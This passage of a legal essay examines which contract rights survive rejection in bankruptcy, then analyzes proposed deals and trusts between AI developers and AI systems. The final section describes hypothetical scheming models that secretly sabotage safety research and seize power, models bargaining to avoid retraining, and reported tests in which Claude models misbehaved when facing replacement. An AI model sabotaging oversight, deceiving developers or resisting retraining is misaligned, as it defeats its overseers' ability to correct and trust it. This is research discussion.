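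The two law firms on the winning side in *Nine Point* disagree about what the decision means for these cases. Jones Day thinks they are still good law, because a promise not to compete is valuable even if the debtor does nothing further, whereas a promise to buy services from one supplier has no value until the debtor buys some. Proskauer finds the older cases "plainly at odds" with *Nine Point*, because exclusivity clauses and promises not to compete both require the debtor to refrain from doing something. It expects courts to examine them more closely. Jones Day's distinction fits the narrow reason for the decision, and Proskauer's doubt follows from the broad one.

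### Getting back the counterparty's own property

A debtor sometimes holds property that belongs to the other party to a contract. In *In re The Ground Round, Inc.* (2007), the First Circuit held that the other party can compel the return of that property after the debtor rejects the contract. The debtor, a restaurant company, held a liquor license that its landlord had a right to get back when the lease ended. The landlord's interest was not property under state law, but the First Circuit treated it as property in bankruptcy.

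This case shows that a right can survive even when the debtor has to act, here by transferring a liquor license. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the trademark license, Kayatta's distinction between recovering one's own property and using the debtor's property no longer decides whether a right survives. It still matters for the remedy, because a court is more likely to order a debtor to hand over something the debtor never owned.

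### One promise under three tests

The decisions suggest three ways to identify a right that survives:

- **Independent use:** whether the counterparty can use the right without the debtor doing anything.
- **Property:** whether the debtor gave up an interest in a particular asset. A useful check is whether the right would bind someone who bought the asset outside bankruptcy.
- **Forced performance:** whether enforcing the right would make the debtor carry out the performance it has rejected.

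Mission and Tempnology can disagree over Mission's exclusive right to Tempnology's towels. Suppose Tempnology rejects the contract, stops supplying Mission and wants to sell its towels to a national chain. Mission still has its perpetual patent license, so it can have another factory make cooling towels, but Mission would earn more if Tempnology stayed out of the market.

Mission seems to pass the independent-use test, because it can make and sell its own towels and Tempnology only has to stay out of that market. But the *Nine Point* footnote suggests that refraining from sales is a kind of performance, in which case Mission fails the test. Exclusivity also differs from a license in practice, because a licensee can use the license as a defense if the owner sues, while Mission would have to sue Tempnology to enforce its exclusivity.

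The result under the property test depends on how a court describes the promise. If Tempnology gave Mission an exclusive license to use its patents for towels, a buyer of the patents would have to respect that license, and the right survives. If Tempnology only promised to limit whom it would sell to, Mission has a claim for damages. The First Circuit preferred the second description when it interpreted section 365(n), and other courts might well follow it.

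Under the forced-performance test, Mission has a reasonable case. Tempnology would not have to fill any of Mission's orders, and it could concentrate on socks and yoga mats. But if towels were the only product that sold well, Tempnology might have to choose between selling them to Mission and closing down, which would be close to Nine Point's position. The result of the test would then depend on the debtor's finances, the sort of case-by-case judgment Easterbrook wanted to avoid.

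The same tests can be compared with what courts have actually decided:

| Right | Usable without the debtor acting? | Interest in property? | Forces the rejected performance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission's trademark license | Yes | Disputed | No | Survived |
| Sir Speedy's protection from competition | Yes, if refraining is not an act | No | No | Survived |
| The landlord's right to the liquor license | No | Yes | Only the return of the license | Survived |
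| The covenants in *Sanchez* | Probably not | Yes, under Texas law | Perhaps | Survived |
| Caliber's dedications | No | No, under North Dakota law | Yes | Ended |
| Mission's exclusive right to sell towels | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on Tempnology's other business | Undecided under the general rule |

No single test explains every result. The property test explains the liquor license and the Texas covenants but not the promises not to compete. The independent-use test does not easily explain the liquor license. A combination works better. If the debtor gave up an interest in property, or never owned the property, the counterparty keeps its right. For other promises, the court asks whether enforcement would push the debtor back into the dealings it has rejected. This combination fits all the results in the table, but it is a reconstruction that the Supreme Court has not adopted.

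The hardest question is whether refraining from an act counts as performance, which would also matter for a developer's promise not to delete or retrain a model. In ordinary contract law it does, since a person performs a promise not to compete by not competing. A court that applied this rule literally would hold that rejection ends nearly every negative covenant and leaves the counterparty with damages. Decisions on promises not to compete suggest that such promises can survive, but they predate *Mission* and mostly concern a different part of the Code.

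### Options, notice, confidentiality and arbitration

Ropes & Gray predicted that *Mission* would give new arguments to parties to many other kinds of contracts, including options. An option to buy an asset is harder to protect than a license because, although the holder can exercise it alone by giving notice, the debtor then has to transfer the asset. A court order to transfer it would usually force the performance that the debtor has rejected. The holder of an option on land has a better chance, because in many states the option binds a later buyer who knows about it, so it may count as an interest in property.

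A right of first refusal, which lets the holder match someone else's offer, raises the same difficulty because the debtor has to tell the holder about the offer and then sell to the holder instead. Mission had such rights over distribution in additional countries, but the courts did not rule on them separately.

Kayatta's other example, a right to advance notice, is easier because giving notice is something the debtor has to do. If a company outside bankruptcy stops performing without the notice it promised, it owes damages for the lack of notice, and after rejection those damages would be a prepetition claim. So his fear that notice rights would survive along with trademark licenses seems misplaced.

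Judge Kayatta, writing for the First Circuit, was more sympathetic to promises of confidentiality. He suggested that a negative covenant, a promise not to do something, might survive if it is closely tied to an intellectual-property license, is necessary for the license to work, and does not seriously restrict the debtor's reorganization. He cited a 1996 Illinois bankruptcy decision that a district court had partly reversed the next year, and he left the question open. A counterparty whose own secrets are in the debtor's files has a stronger position, because trade-secret law may forbid the debtor to disclose them whether or not the contract does, and rejection releases a debtor only from its contractual duties.

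Arbitration clauses fit none of the tests well. Arbitration requires the debtor to take part, and the clause gives the other side no interest in property. Yet in 1987 a Massachusetts federal court enforced an arbitration clause in a natural-gas contract that the bankrupt importer Distrigas had rejected. The rule that rejection is a breach explains this better than the tests do. Companies agree to arbitrate largely because one of them may break the contract, so a breach can hardly release them from the agreement to arbitrate. Bankruptcy judges can still refuse to send some disputes to arbitration, particularly those that depend on the Bankruptcy Code itself.

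## How a surviving right can still be lost or prove worth little

The Supreme Court ruled in May 2019 that Mission had kept the right to use the Coolcore name, but the license had already expired in July 2016, while Mission was still appealing. Tempnology, by then renamed Old Cold, also told the justices that its estate had paid out everything it had.

### Whether there was still a case to decide

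Federal courts can decide only live disputes, so the U.S. Supreme Court first had to consider whether a ruling could still affect Mission. Mission sought lost profits because the bankruptcy court had ruled in November 2015 that its trademark license had ended, and Mission had then not used the marks through the rest of the license's term.

Tempnology replied that Mission had lost nothing, because it never used the marks during those months. Kagan thought this "gets things backward", since the lost profits were those Mission would have made by using them. Tempnology also argued that Mission had chosen not to use the marks, as the bankruptcy court had not issued an injunction. Kagan answered that Mission didn't have to defy a clear ruling, and risk more legal trouble, to preserve its claim. The case could also continue even though the estate was empty, because courts often decide cases against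 insolvent defendants, and Mission could try to have earlier payments to other creditors reversed.

Tempnology's remaining argument, that it had only asked a court for a ruling, was harder to answer. Kagan did not decide whether asking for a ruling could make it liable. She wrote that no court had considered the question and that it had "no obvious answer". The case could continue because Tempnology might still have to pay.

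Gorsuch did not think Mission's damages claim was enough to keep the case alive, because the law must allow damages for the wrong in question. The First Amendment protects the right to go to court, and someone who does so without malice normally owes the other side nothing for the consequences. Mission had not accused Tempnology of malice. Gorsuch would have dismissed the case and waited for one with more at stake.

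The majority was probably right that an uncertain claim is still a claim, but Gorsuch had found a weakness in Mission's position. A license survives rejection largely because the licensee can use it without the debtor's help, which also makes it hard to blame the debtor when the licensee doesn't use it. Tempnology interfered with Mission's license only by persuading a judge to adopt a view of the law that turned out to be wrong. A licensee in this position can ask for a stay of the ruling during the appeal, but if the courts refuse, it may have nobody to sue for the months it lost.

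### Where Tempnology's money went

Mission's main rival for the money was Schleicher & Stebbins Hotels, Tempnology's only secured lender. The lender claimed $5.55 million for loans made before the filing, and the bankruptcy court let it lend up to $1.45 million more during the case. Its liens covered all of Tempnology's property. Nobody challenged the liens by the court's deadlines in November and December 2015, according to the history in *In re Old Cold, LLC* (Kayatta, 2020).

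Mission and the lender bid against each other for the business on November 5, 2015. The lender could make a credit bid, paying with the debt Tempnology already owed it. Mission had to offer cash and eventually stopped bidding. Both final bids left the same assets in the estate: inventory, unpaid customer bills and $600,000 in cash, worth about $800,000 altogether.

Mission objected to the sale, arguing among other things that much of the lender's debt was really an investment in the company, which would have ranked behind Mission's claim. The bankruptcy court disagreed and approved the sale. The sale was hard to reverse on appeal because section 363(m) protects a good-faith buyer unless someone obtains a stay before the sale closes. Justia's *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Old Cold, LLC* (2018) summarizes the First Circuit's ruling that the lender was a good-faith buyer and that Mission's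 other challenges were moot.

By June 2018 the estate had $527,292 in cash. On the same day that Mission asked the Supreme Court to hear the trademark case, the lender asked the bankruptcy court for permission to take the cash. Mission warned that if it won, there might be no money left to pay it, but the bankruptcy court ruled for the lender. In late November, a month after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case, the Bankruptcy Appellate Panel refused to delay the payment. The lender demanded the cash the next day, and Tempnology handed it over.

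Mission argued on appeal that the lender had given up its liens on the leftover assets during the auction. It said that its own bid would have left those assets free of liens for other creditors, and that the lender had matched that bid. In October 2020, Kayatta called the argument "poppycock". He wrote that if it were correct, someone could wipe out a lender's lien on a truck by buying the truck from the estate for $1, keeping only the rearview mirror and leaving the rest behind, and bankruptcy sales would become "lien laundries".

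Kayatta agreed with Mission that the appeal was not moot, since a court could have ordered the lender to return the cash. But the lender's liens were valid and exceeded the value of what remained. Even if Mission's lost profits had counted as an expense of the bankruptcy case, they would not have ranked ahead of a lender with a lien on everything. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *First Circuit Won't Allow a Lien to Be Waived by Implication* notes that nothing was left in the estate by the time Mission won in the Supreme Court.

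Mission's damages claims, for the periods before and after the filing, were still undecided. LexBlog reported in October 2020 that the two sides had agreed in 2019 to postpone them until the First Circuit ruled, and that the bankruptcy case remained open. There appears to be no published record of how the claims ended.

Mission might have done better if it had negotiated its own lien in 2012 or challenged the lender's liens before the 2015 deadlines. Neither would have been certain to work, but winning the argument about rejection was no substitute for either.

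### Selling the property free and clear

A debtor that can't cancel a license or lease by rejecting it may try to sell the underlying property without it. Section 363(f) allows a debtor in Chapter 11, or a bankruptcy trustee, to sell property "free and clear of any interest" that someone else has in it. The sale can take place early in the case. If it is outside the ordinary course of business, the debtor must give notice and the court must hold a hearing if anyone objects. At least one of five conditions must also be true:

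| Condition | How it might apply to a license |
|---|---|
| Nonbankruptcy law permits a sale free of the interest | Often not met, since a buyer of a patent normally takes it subject to existing licenses |
| The holder of the interest consents | Silence can count as consent if the licensee had proper notice |
| The interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all liens on the property | Does not apply, because a license is not a lien |
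| The interest is in genuine dispute | Possible if the parties are already fighting over whether the license is valid |
| A court could make the holder accept money instead | Uncertain, and likely to depend on the remedies available outside bankruptcy |

Most of the leading cases concern leases. One involved Qualitech, which owned a steel mill in Pittsboro, Indiana. Precision Industries leased land there for ten years at $1 a year and built a warehouse on it to supply the mill. Qualitech filed for Chapter 11 in March 1999, less than a month after signing the lease. Its senior lenders bought nearly all its assets with a $180 million credit bid, and the court's order gave them the property free of other interests. Precision knew about the hearing but did not object. After talks about keeping its contracts failed, Precision padlocked the warehouse and left, and the new owner changed the locks.

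The Seventh Circuit held in *Precision Industries, Inc. v. Qualitech Steel SBQ, LLC* (Rovner, 2003) that section 365(h)'s special rule for tenants did not help Precision. That rule applies when a debtor rejects a lease, but Qualitech had sold the land instead. The court found nothing in the Code that made the power to sell subject to the tenant's right to stay.

Rovner pointed out that section 363(e) lets anyone with an interest in the property ask for "adequate protection", and the court must then prohibit the sale or attach whatever conditions are needed to provide it. Precision never asked for this protection. A tenant that does ask may not get to stay, but it should at least receive the value of its lease, typically out of the sale proceeds.

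The Ninth Circuit took the same view in *In the Matter of Spanish Peaks Holdings II, LLC* (Block, 2017), a case about a Montana ski resort. James Dolan, one of the resort's founders, had controlled the companies on both sides of two leases. One lease gave a restaurant company its premises for 99 years at $1,000 a year, although the market rent was between $40,000 and $100,000. After the resort went bankrupt, the trustee sold it for $26.1 million. The tenants objected to losing their leases but did not ask for adequate protection until after the sale.

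Qualitech and Precision had not disputed that the sale in their case met one of the five conditions. In the resort's case, Block concluded that the sale met the condition that nonbankruptcy law permit a sale free of the leases. Under Montana law, foreclosing on a mortgage ends any later lease of the property, and he thought it was enough that the resort's lender could have foreclosed, even though no foreclosure took place. In *Dishi & Sons v. Bay Condos* (2014), a New York federal court had read that condition more narrowly, to cover only sales the owner could make free of other parties' interests. That reading seems closer to the wording, which refers to a sale of the property and not to a lender's remedies. But Block reasonably answered that the Code protects the rights tenants have outside bankruptcy and is not supposed to improve them.

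Licensees should therefore find out whether the licensor's lender has a lien on the property. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a nonexclusive licensee in the ordinary course of business takes its license free of a lien that the licensor created, so a foreclosure should not end the license. Licensees with an exclusive license or an unusual one-off arrangement may not have this protection. They can ask the lender for a non-disturbance agreement, which the Montana tenants did not have. In such an agreement, the lender promises to respect the license if it forecloses.

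Many bankruptcy courts disagree with the Seventh and Ninth Circuits. They think a specific rule protecting tenants should override a general power to sell, and that the rule would be almost useless if a debtor could avoid it by selling the building. In *In re Royal Street Bistro* (2022), the Fifth Circuit declined to stop a sale of New Orleans properties free of their leases, but it expressed doubts about the Seventh and Ninth Circuits' reasoning.

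The New Jersey bankruptcy court that protected the Crumbs licensees also extended the tenants' argument to licenses. Crumbs, a cupcake chain, had licensed its trademarks and trade secrets to six companies before it went bankrupt and sold its assets. Kaplan (2014), in *In re Crumbs Bake Shop, Inc*, held that the sale did not end the licenses because the licensees had not consented. Their failure to object didn't count as consent, since they had no adequate notice of what they might lose. The reference to licenses was ten words in a 29-page draft order, inside a 129-page court filing. Kaplan suspected a "calculated effort to camouflage" what the sale would do.

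It's not clear whether *Mission* makes licenses safer from this kind of sale. The decision gives licensees a good argument that a buyer should get the trademark still subject to the license, because the estate has only what the debtor had. But section 363(f) expressly allows a sale free of other people's interests, while nothing in section 365 allows a debtor to take back a license. *Mission* also weakens part of Kaplan's reasoning as it applies to trademarks. He treated the licensees as protected by section 365(n), a specific rule that overrides the general power to sell. Mission Product kept its trademark license under section 365(g), which is itself a general rule, so trademark licensees have no specific rule to rely on. Patent licensees can still make Kaplan's argument.

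To sell property free of a license, a debtor has to show that the license is an "interest" in the property. Tempnology, though, had told the Supreme Court that Mission had no property interest in the Coolcore marks. A court following Rovner's broad reading might still find an "interest", but it would be awkward for a debtor to make both arguments.

It may also matter whether the debtor rejects the contract before selling the property. Block stressed that the Montana trustee had not rejected the leases before the sale, and he left open what would happen if a debtor did. ABI suggested that earlier rejection might not have changed the result, since a foreclosure would still have ended the tenants' right to stay. That reasoning would not apply to a license that can survive foreclosure. The lender in Mission's case bought Tempnology's assets free of all encumbrances, but the Supreme Court did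 not discuss whether the sale affected the trademark license.

Until the law is clearer, a counterparty that hears of a planned sale should object before the hearing, request adequate protection, and ask the court to list its right among those that survive the sale. Adequate protection can be something other than money, and the New York court in *Dishi & Sons* thought it could mean letting the tenant stay.

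### Undoing the original grant

A debtor or bankruptcy trustee can also attack the transaction that created the right. *Mission* did not change their powers to undo, or "avoid," transfers. Under section 548, they can undo certain transfers that the debtor made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and they generally have two years after the filing to sue.

One ground is actual fraud, meaning the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The other is that the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value. On this second ground, the estate usually also has to show that the debtor was in financial trouble. The debtor might have been insolvent or become insolvent because of the transfer, had too little capital left to run its business, or expected to take on debts it could not pay.

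Suppose an insolvent company sells a perpetual license worth $2 million for $300,000 and files for bankruptcy 18 months later. The estate could probably undo the license, even if both sides were honest. A licensee that acted in good faith would keep some protection for the $300,000 it paid, but it would lose the rest of the bargain. If the company had been financially healthy before and after the sale, the low price alone would not be enough to undo the license.

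If the company filed after 30 months instead, section 548 would no longer apply. The estate could still try section 544(b), which lets it use an actual creditor's rights under state law. Many states allow four years for these claims.

The restaurant lease in Montana might have attracted such a claim, in part because the rent was very low and the same person controlled both companies. But the lease dated from 2007, and the resort did not file for bankruptcy until October 2011. The free-and-clear sale removed the lease without anyone having to prove that the landlord was insolvent in 2007. Kagan had worried that rejection would let debtors get around the limits on avoidance. A broad reading of section 363(f) raises a similar concern, although Congress attached conditions to that power.

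The best precaution is to pay a fair price while the other company is solvent, and to keep an independent valuation and the company's accounts as evidence. Completing the transfer promptly also helps, because the two-year period may not start until the transfer would be valid against a later buyer. For a lease of land, completing the transfer often means recording the lease. Section 544(a) separately lets a bankruptcy trustee set aside some unrecorded interests in land, even if the price was fair. Neither Precision nor the second tenant in Montana had recorded its lease.

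### When the support ends

A license can survive everything described so far and still be useless because nobody maintains the product. Rejection lets the debtor stop supporting it, and a company running out of money may have stopped already. Kaplan gives the example of a software company that rejects a license. The company would not have to provide updates or maintenance, even if the customer kept its rights under section 365(n).

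Suppose a program saves a business $100,000 a year, and the developer charges $20,000 a year to maintain it. After the developer rejects the contract, another firm offers to do the work for $120,000 a year, because it would first have to learn unfamiliar code. The business would now lose $20,000 a year by using the program, so it stops. It has lost a benefit of $80,000 a year, and at 5 cents on the dollar, its claim for each year is worth $4,000.

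A sale can make the problem worse by separating the property from the contract. The buyer of Crumbs's assets acquired the trademarks and recipes but not the license agreements. Kaplan therefore held that royalties due after the sale belonged to Crumbs. The licensees would be paying a company that had closed its shops, while the brand belonged to a buyer that had not wanted them as licensees. Such a buyer has little reason to help them, except to protect the brand's value.

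Before signing, a licensee can arrange to pay for support month by month instead of years in advance. It can also ask for whatever it would need to manage without the licensor: source code, technical documents, spare parts, and permission to modify the product or hire someone else to repair it. Mission's perpetual license already gave it that kind of permission. Its trademark license was less useful by itself, because Mission still needed a supply of cooling towels that it could properly sell under the Coolcore name.

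### A promise to pay later

Someone who has only a promise of future payment gets very little help from *Mission*, because there is no granted right to keep using.

The Third Circuit dealt with such a promise in *In re Mallinckrodt PLC* (2024). In 2001 a drug company that is now part of Sanofi sold Questcor the rights to a medicine called Acthar Gel for $100,000 plus a perpetual royalty of 1 percent of annual net sales above $10 million. Mallinckrodt bought Questcor in 2014 and filed for Chapter 11 in 2020. It wanted to keep selling the medicine without paying the royalty.

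Sanofi argued that it had no claim to a year's royalty until that year's sales passed $10 million. If so, royalties on sales after the bankruptcy would be new debts, which Mallinckrodt would have to pay in full. The Third Circuit disagreed because Sanofi's right to the royalties came from the 2001 contract. The amount depended on future sales, but the Bankruptcy Code's definition of a claim includes rights to payment that depend on future events. Mallinckrodt could therefore discharge the royalties along with its other old debts.

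With annual sales of $510 million, for example, the royalty would be 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million. Ten years of royalties would come to $50 million, ignoring interest. A prepetition claim for that amount, paid at 5 cents on the dollar, would be worth $2.5 million.

Sanofi could not use the rules on executory contracts to get more, because it had already handed over the rights to the medicine and had no significant work left to do. Mallinckrodt therefore did not have to choose between assuming the contract and giving up its benefits. Sanofi was in much the same position as a supplier who delivers goods on credit to a customer that then goes bankrupt, though the result may look unfair because Mallinckrodt kept the medicine and the income from it.

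The court suggested other ways Sanofi could have arranged the deal. If Sanofi had licensed the medicine instead of selling the rights to it, Mallinckrodt would probably have had to assume the license, and pay the royalties, to keep selling the medicine. Sanofi could also have kept a lien on the rights it sold, or shared ownership through a joint venture. Each option would have required Sanofi to bargain in 2001 for more than a promise.

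The same precautions apply to other promises to pay money later. The recipient can ask for collateral, or ask the company to put the money in a separate trust at the start. Money that has already left the company is much safer than a promise, although the estate may still be able to recover it under the avoidance rules. These arrangements have to be in place before the company gets into trouble, because once it does, other creditors will be asking for the same protection.

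## What a developer might promise an AI system, and who would hold the rights

Sanofi lost its claim to full royalties, but it had signed its own contract and could argue its own case in court, which an AI system cannot do. Even so, some AI safety researchers want developers to make promises to AI systems, and most of their proposals give the legal rights to a human or an organization. These proposals are for AI-benefiting arrangements, which are contracts or trusts that commit a developer to do, give or refrain from something for an AI system's sake.

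### Why anyone would bargain with an AI system

The usual reason is fear that a model will turn out to be misaligned, which means that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. A misaligned model has a motive to hide those goals, since a developer that discovered them would probably retrain it or stop using it. In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggested paying such a model to come forward. They made the case in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their goals.)

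In one hypothetical scenario, a model has taken over a company's software engineering by March 2028. It would like to seize power but expects to fail, so it mostly follows instructions and occasionally sabotages research that might expose it, without being caught. In December the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually seizes power. A deal with the earlier model might have prevented this. That model could have shown how it deceives people, pointed out security holes and stopped the sabotage. In return it would have received resources to spend on any harmless purpose, though it would have received most of them only once humans could check whether it had kept its word.

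The proposal concerns "early" models, with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a model can expect a newer one to replace it soon, and the newer one may not share its goals. It can't openly negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet, but humans can make it an offer today. It may also want something cheap to provide, such as better treatment of animals.

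Whether a model accepts depends heavily on whether it believes the offer. Suppose a model values complete control of the future at 1,000 points and has a 1 percent chance of getting it, so an attempt is worth 10 points. Its developer offers a payment that the model values at 40. If the model thinks the developer is 50 percent likely to pay, the offer is worth 20 points and the model should accept. At 10 percent, the offer is worth only 4 points, less than the attempt. The developer could raise the payment, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly high offer may be less credible. Even an honest developer might go bankrupt before it pays, so a careful model would also consider the company's finances.

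There is a little experimental evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they wanted to see whether this would stop the model from lying to them. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. But offering money made no more difference than letting the model raise its objection directly with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. For some models, a chance to be heard may work as well as payment. The experiment is weaker evidence about a model with a serious plan to seize power.

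It also leaves open whether Claude wanted anything at all. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood, told Transformer that this doesn't matter as long as AI systems act as though they can make deals.

### Reasons for doubt

Stephen Fowler, a commenter on Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), thinks this research could do more harm than good. He worries that it makes blackmail by AI systems more credible and gives a manipulative system another way to influence people. He does not want prominent researchers to feel obligated to a machine, and he fears that some of them would start negotiating on their own. His objection is strongest against the legal design that Nardo describes, which depends on that sense of personal obligation.

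The model also has reasons to distrust the developer. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, and Pan pointed out that developers have a special incentive to trick a model into revealing its misalignment. A model that confesses may get nothing and then lose its goals in retraining. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that the company publicly announce a phrase, promise to tell the truth whenever the phrase appears, and filter it out of messages from outsiders. The paper also suggests compensating a model that harmed its own interests by helping humans, particularly if they had deceived it. The company would need to save the model's weights, and ideally its conversations, to work out later what it owed.

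Humans may also struggle to check whether the model has kept its side of a deal. They can confirm a security hole soon after the model reports it, but they may need years to find out whether its safety research was honest. An agreement made in one conversation may not bind the same model in thousands of others, although training the model on documents about the deal might help. Payment can also create bad incentives. As Transformer notes, a model that can sell evidence of its own scheming for $5,000 apiece might scheme more and save the evidence to sell.

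Mohseni (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, which models humans and AI as two parties dividing the world's resources. Suppose AI makes resources twice as productive for humans. People would then need more than half of the resources to be better off than before AI. That leaves the AI with a little under half, from which it can produce, say, almost 50 units of what it wants. If the AI could take everything, trade would still be better for it if it would produce only 40 units without human help, but worse if it would produce 60, unless humans can inflict heavy losses on it or it cares about their welfare. Mohseni concludes that mutual benefit can't substitute for alignment once AI no longer needs people.

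Even so, the proposal could work for early models, which still need people and have little chance of winning a fight. But much of the payment would come years after the most promising time for a deal, and the developer could fail in the meantime.

### Three legal designs

The most ambitious design, proposed by Salib and Goldstein (2026) in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would change the law so that advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. A system might agree to invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power. The developer would owe the computing power to the system itself, which could sue if the developer didn't deliver it. The right to own property matters too, because an AI system's owner can currently take whatever the system earns.

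A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, since a breach might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely on many small trades instead. In their simplified game, a side that attacks while the other remains peaceful gets 5,000 points and the game ends. A trade gives each side only 3 points, but they can trade again. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking. The calculation ignores impatience and assumes that neither side knows when the trading will end. It also assumes that both sides will keep having something worth selling, which Mohseni disputes.

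The second design uses a trust or foundation. In a version described by Redwood Research, trustees would represent the interests of misaligned AI systems without breaking the law or endangering humanity. A developer making a deal would donate money to the foundation and earmark it for a particular system. The system and the trustees would decide how to use the money. They might buy computing time for the system to think about its own values, support a cause it favors, or invest the money and run copies of the system later. Most of the donation would probably stay in escrow until humans could judge whether the system had cooperated. Redwood Research acknowledges that it could be hard to bind trustees legally to such an unusual mission, so the choice of trustees would matter a great deal. The trustee in the AI developer example fits this design.

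Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested the third, which Nardo set out in June 2025. The developer signs separate contracts with several people the AI system trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer. In return, the developer agrees to pay that person if the AI system behaves as required and would spend the money acceptably. The recommendation is meant to make the contract enforceable by giving the person an obligation too. Each person then promises the AI system to spend the money as it asks, but no court would enforce that promise. Nardo gives sixteen examples of people an AI system might trust, including the philosopher Toby Ord and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and suggests adding people from other countries.

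The arrows in this table run from the party that makes each promise to the party that receives it.

| Design | Promise of the benefit | What the developer gets in return | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rights | Developer → AI system, by contract | The AI system's own contractual promise | Legislatures or courts recognize the AI system's rights |
| Chartered trust | Developer → trust, by contract or donation; trust → AI system, through its charter | The AI system's cooperation, plus anything the trust agrees to do | The trustees stay loyal, and courts uphold the charter |
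| Weil's scheme | Developer → human, by contract; human → AI system, by personal promise | The human's recommendation, with the AI system's cooperation as a condition of payment | Courts enforce the contract, and the human keeps the promise |

Nardo sees the designs as a range. An AI system that trusts courts with new kinds of cases might prefer direct rights, while one that trusts particular people more than courts might prefer Weil's scheme. Nardo has come to think that most of the credibility will come from people with a record of keeping promises, and less from the legal arrangements. One commenter pointed out that an AI system can't easily tell whether the contract exists, and Nardo had no good solution. A model that can browse the internet and hold video calls would at least be harder to fool than one that sees only text its developer has filtered.

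Weil's scheme uses an ordinary contract between a developer and a human, so it needs no new law, but it is also subject to ordinary bankruptcy law. The developer may be able to reject the contract if the human still has recommendations to make. Once the human has made them, the contract may no longer be executory, which would leave the human an unpaid creditor, as Sanofi was. The personal promise to the AI system survives in either case, and Nardo extends it to any court settlement the human receives. But the human would have little to spend if the claim were worth only a few cents on the dollar.

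A second risk is that the human's creditors could probably claim the money, since it legally belongs to the human once they receive it. A commenter on Nardo's proposal suggested paying an escrow agent instead, mainly so that the human wouldn't be tempted to keep the money. The developer would have to put up the money at the start, which makes the deal less attractive to it but would help if it later went bankrupt.

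### What developers have actually undertaken

The main public undertaking is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025). The company committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording any preferences the model has about future models. It did not commit to acting on those preferences.

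Anthropic gave several reasons, including users' attachment to particular models, research on old models, and safety, since some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The most speculative reason was the models' own welfare. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then developed a standard process and published a support page.

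Anthropic went further with one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. The company kept the model available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In response to the model's request for somewhere to share its reflections, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter and planned weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available, which is much higher than the cost of storing their weights, rises roughly in proportion to their number.

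These statements are policies, not contracts. They name no other party, require nothing in return, and give no trustee or other human a right to sue for the model's benefit. Courts do sometimes enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, but it is hard to see who could bring such a case for a retired model. Outsiders also have no obvious way to check that the weights still exist.

The stated duration offers little protection in a bankruptcy. A company in Chapter 11 still exists, so such a policy would still apply by its own terms, but the company could change it. In a liquidation, the promised period could end just as the weights went up for sale. Creditors would care about the weights, since Baker Donelson lists fine-tuned model weights among an AI company's most valuable assets.

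Some critics think the promise is already too strong. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that a deployed model turns out to be dangerously good at designing biological weapons. Keeping its weights would then be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might escape. The essay *Model weight preservation* finds this argument fairly persuasive and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more believable than an absolute one.

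Its author also doubts that stored weights would help a model survive in any sense that matters. If scientists kept a person's DNA and later used it to create someone with the same genes, the original person would still be dead. Weights encode far more of a model's psychology than DNA does of a person's, so the comparison is imperfect. But an AI system that accepted the comparison would have little reason to cooperate in exchange for storage alone.

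No other major developer appears to have made a comparable public commitment by December 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's announcement in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and called it a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models.

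No one writing on these deals seems to have analyzed the developer's own insolvency either. Mowshowitz comes close when he suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic does not last. A lawyer who commented on Nardo's proposal asked what would stop a developer from bankrupting the humans in Weil's scheme, and wondered about compulsory insurance or escrow. That question concerns the humans' bankruptcy rather than the developer's, though escrow would help with both.

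### The benefits on offer

Taken together, the proposals and Anthropic's policies contain seven kinds of benefit.

| Benefit | What it would involve | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved weights | Storing the model, perhaps with records of its conversations | Anthropic policy for the weights |
| Continued operation | Keeping a retired model available to users or giving it somewhere to publish | Done for Claude Opus 3 |
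| Computing time | Letting the AI system run for its own purposes | Proposed |
| Money | A donation to a trust, or a payment to humans who spend it as the AI system asks | Proposed; researchers donated $4,000 after one experiment |
| A say before retirement | An interview and a record of the model's preferences | Anthropic policy, with no duty to act on the answers |
| Limits on retraining | No change to the AI system's goals without its consent | Discussed by Salib and Goldstein, who doubt that it would work alone |
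| Honesty in negotiation | No fake offers, and compensation for a model that loses out through deception | Proposed by Redwood Research |

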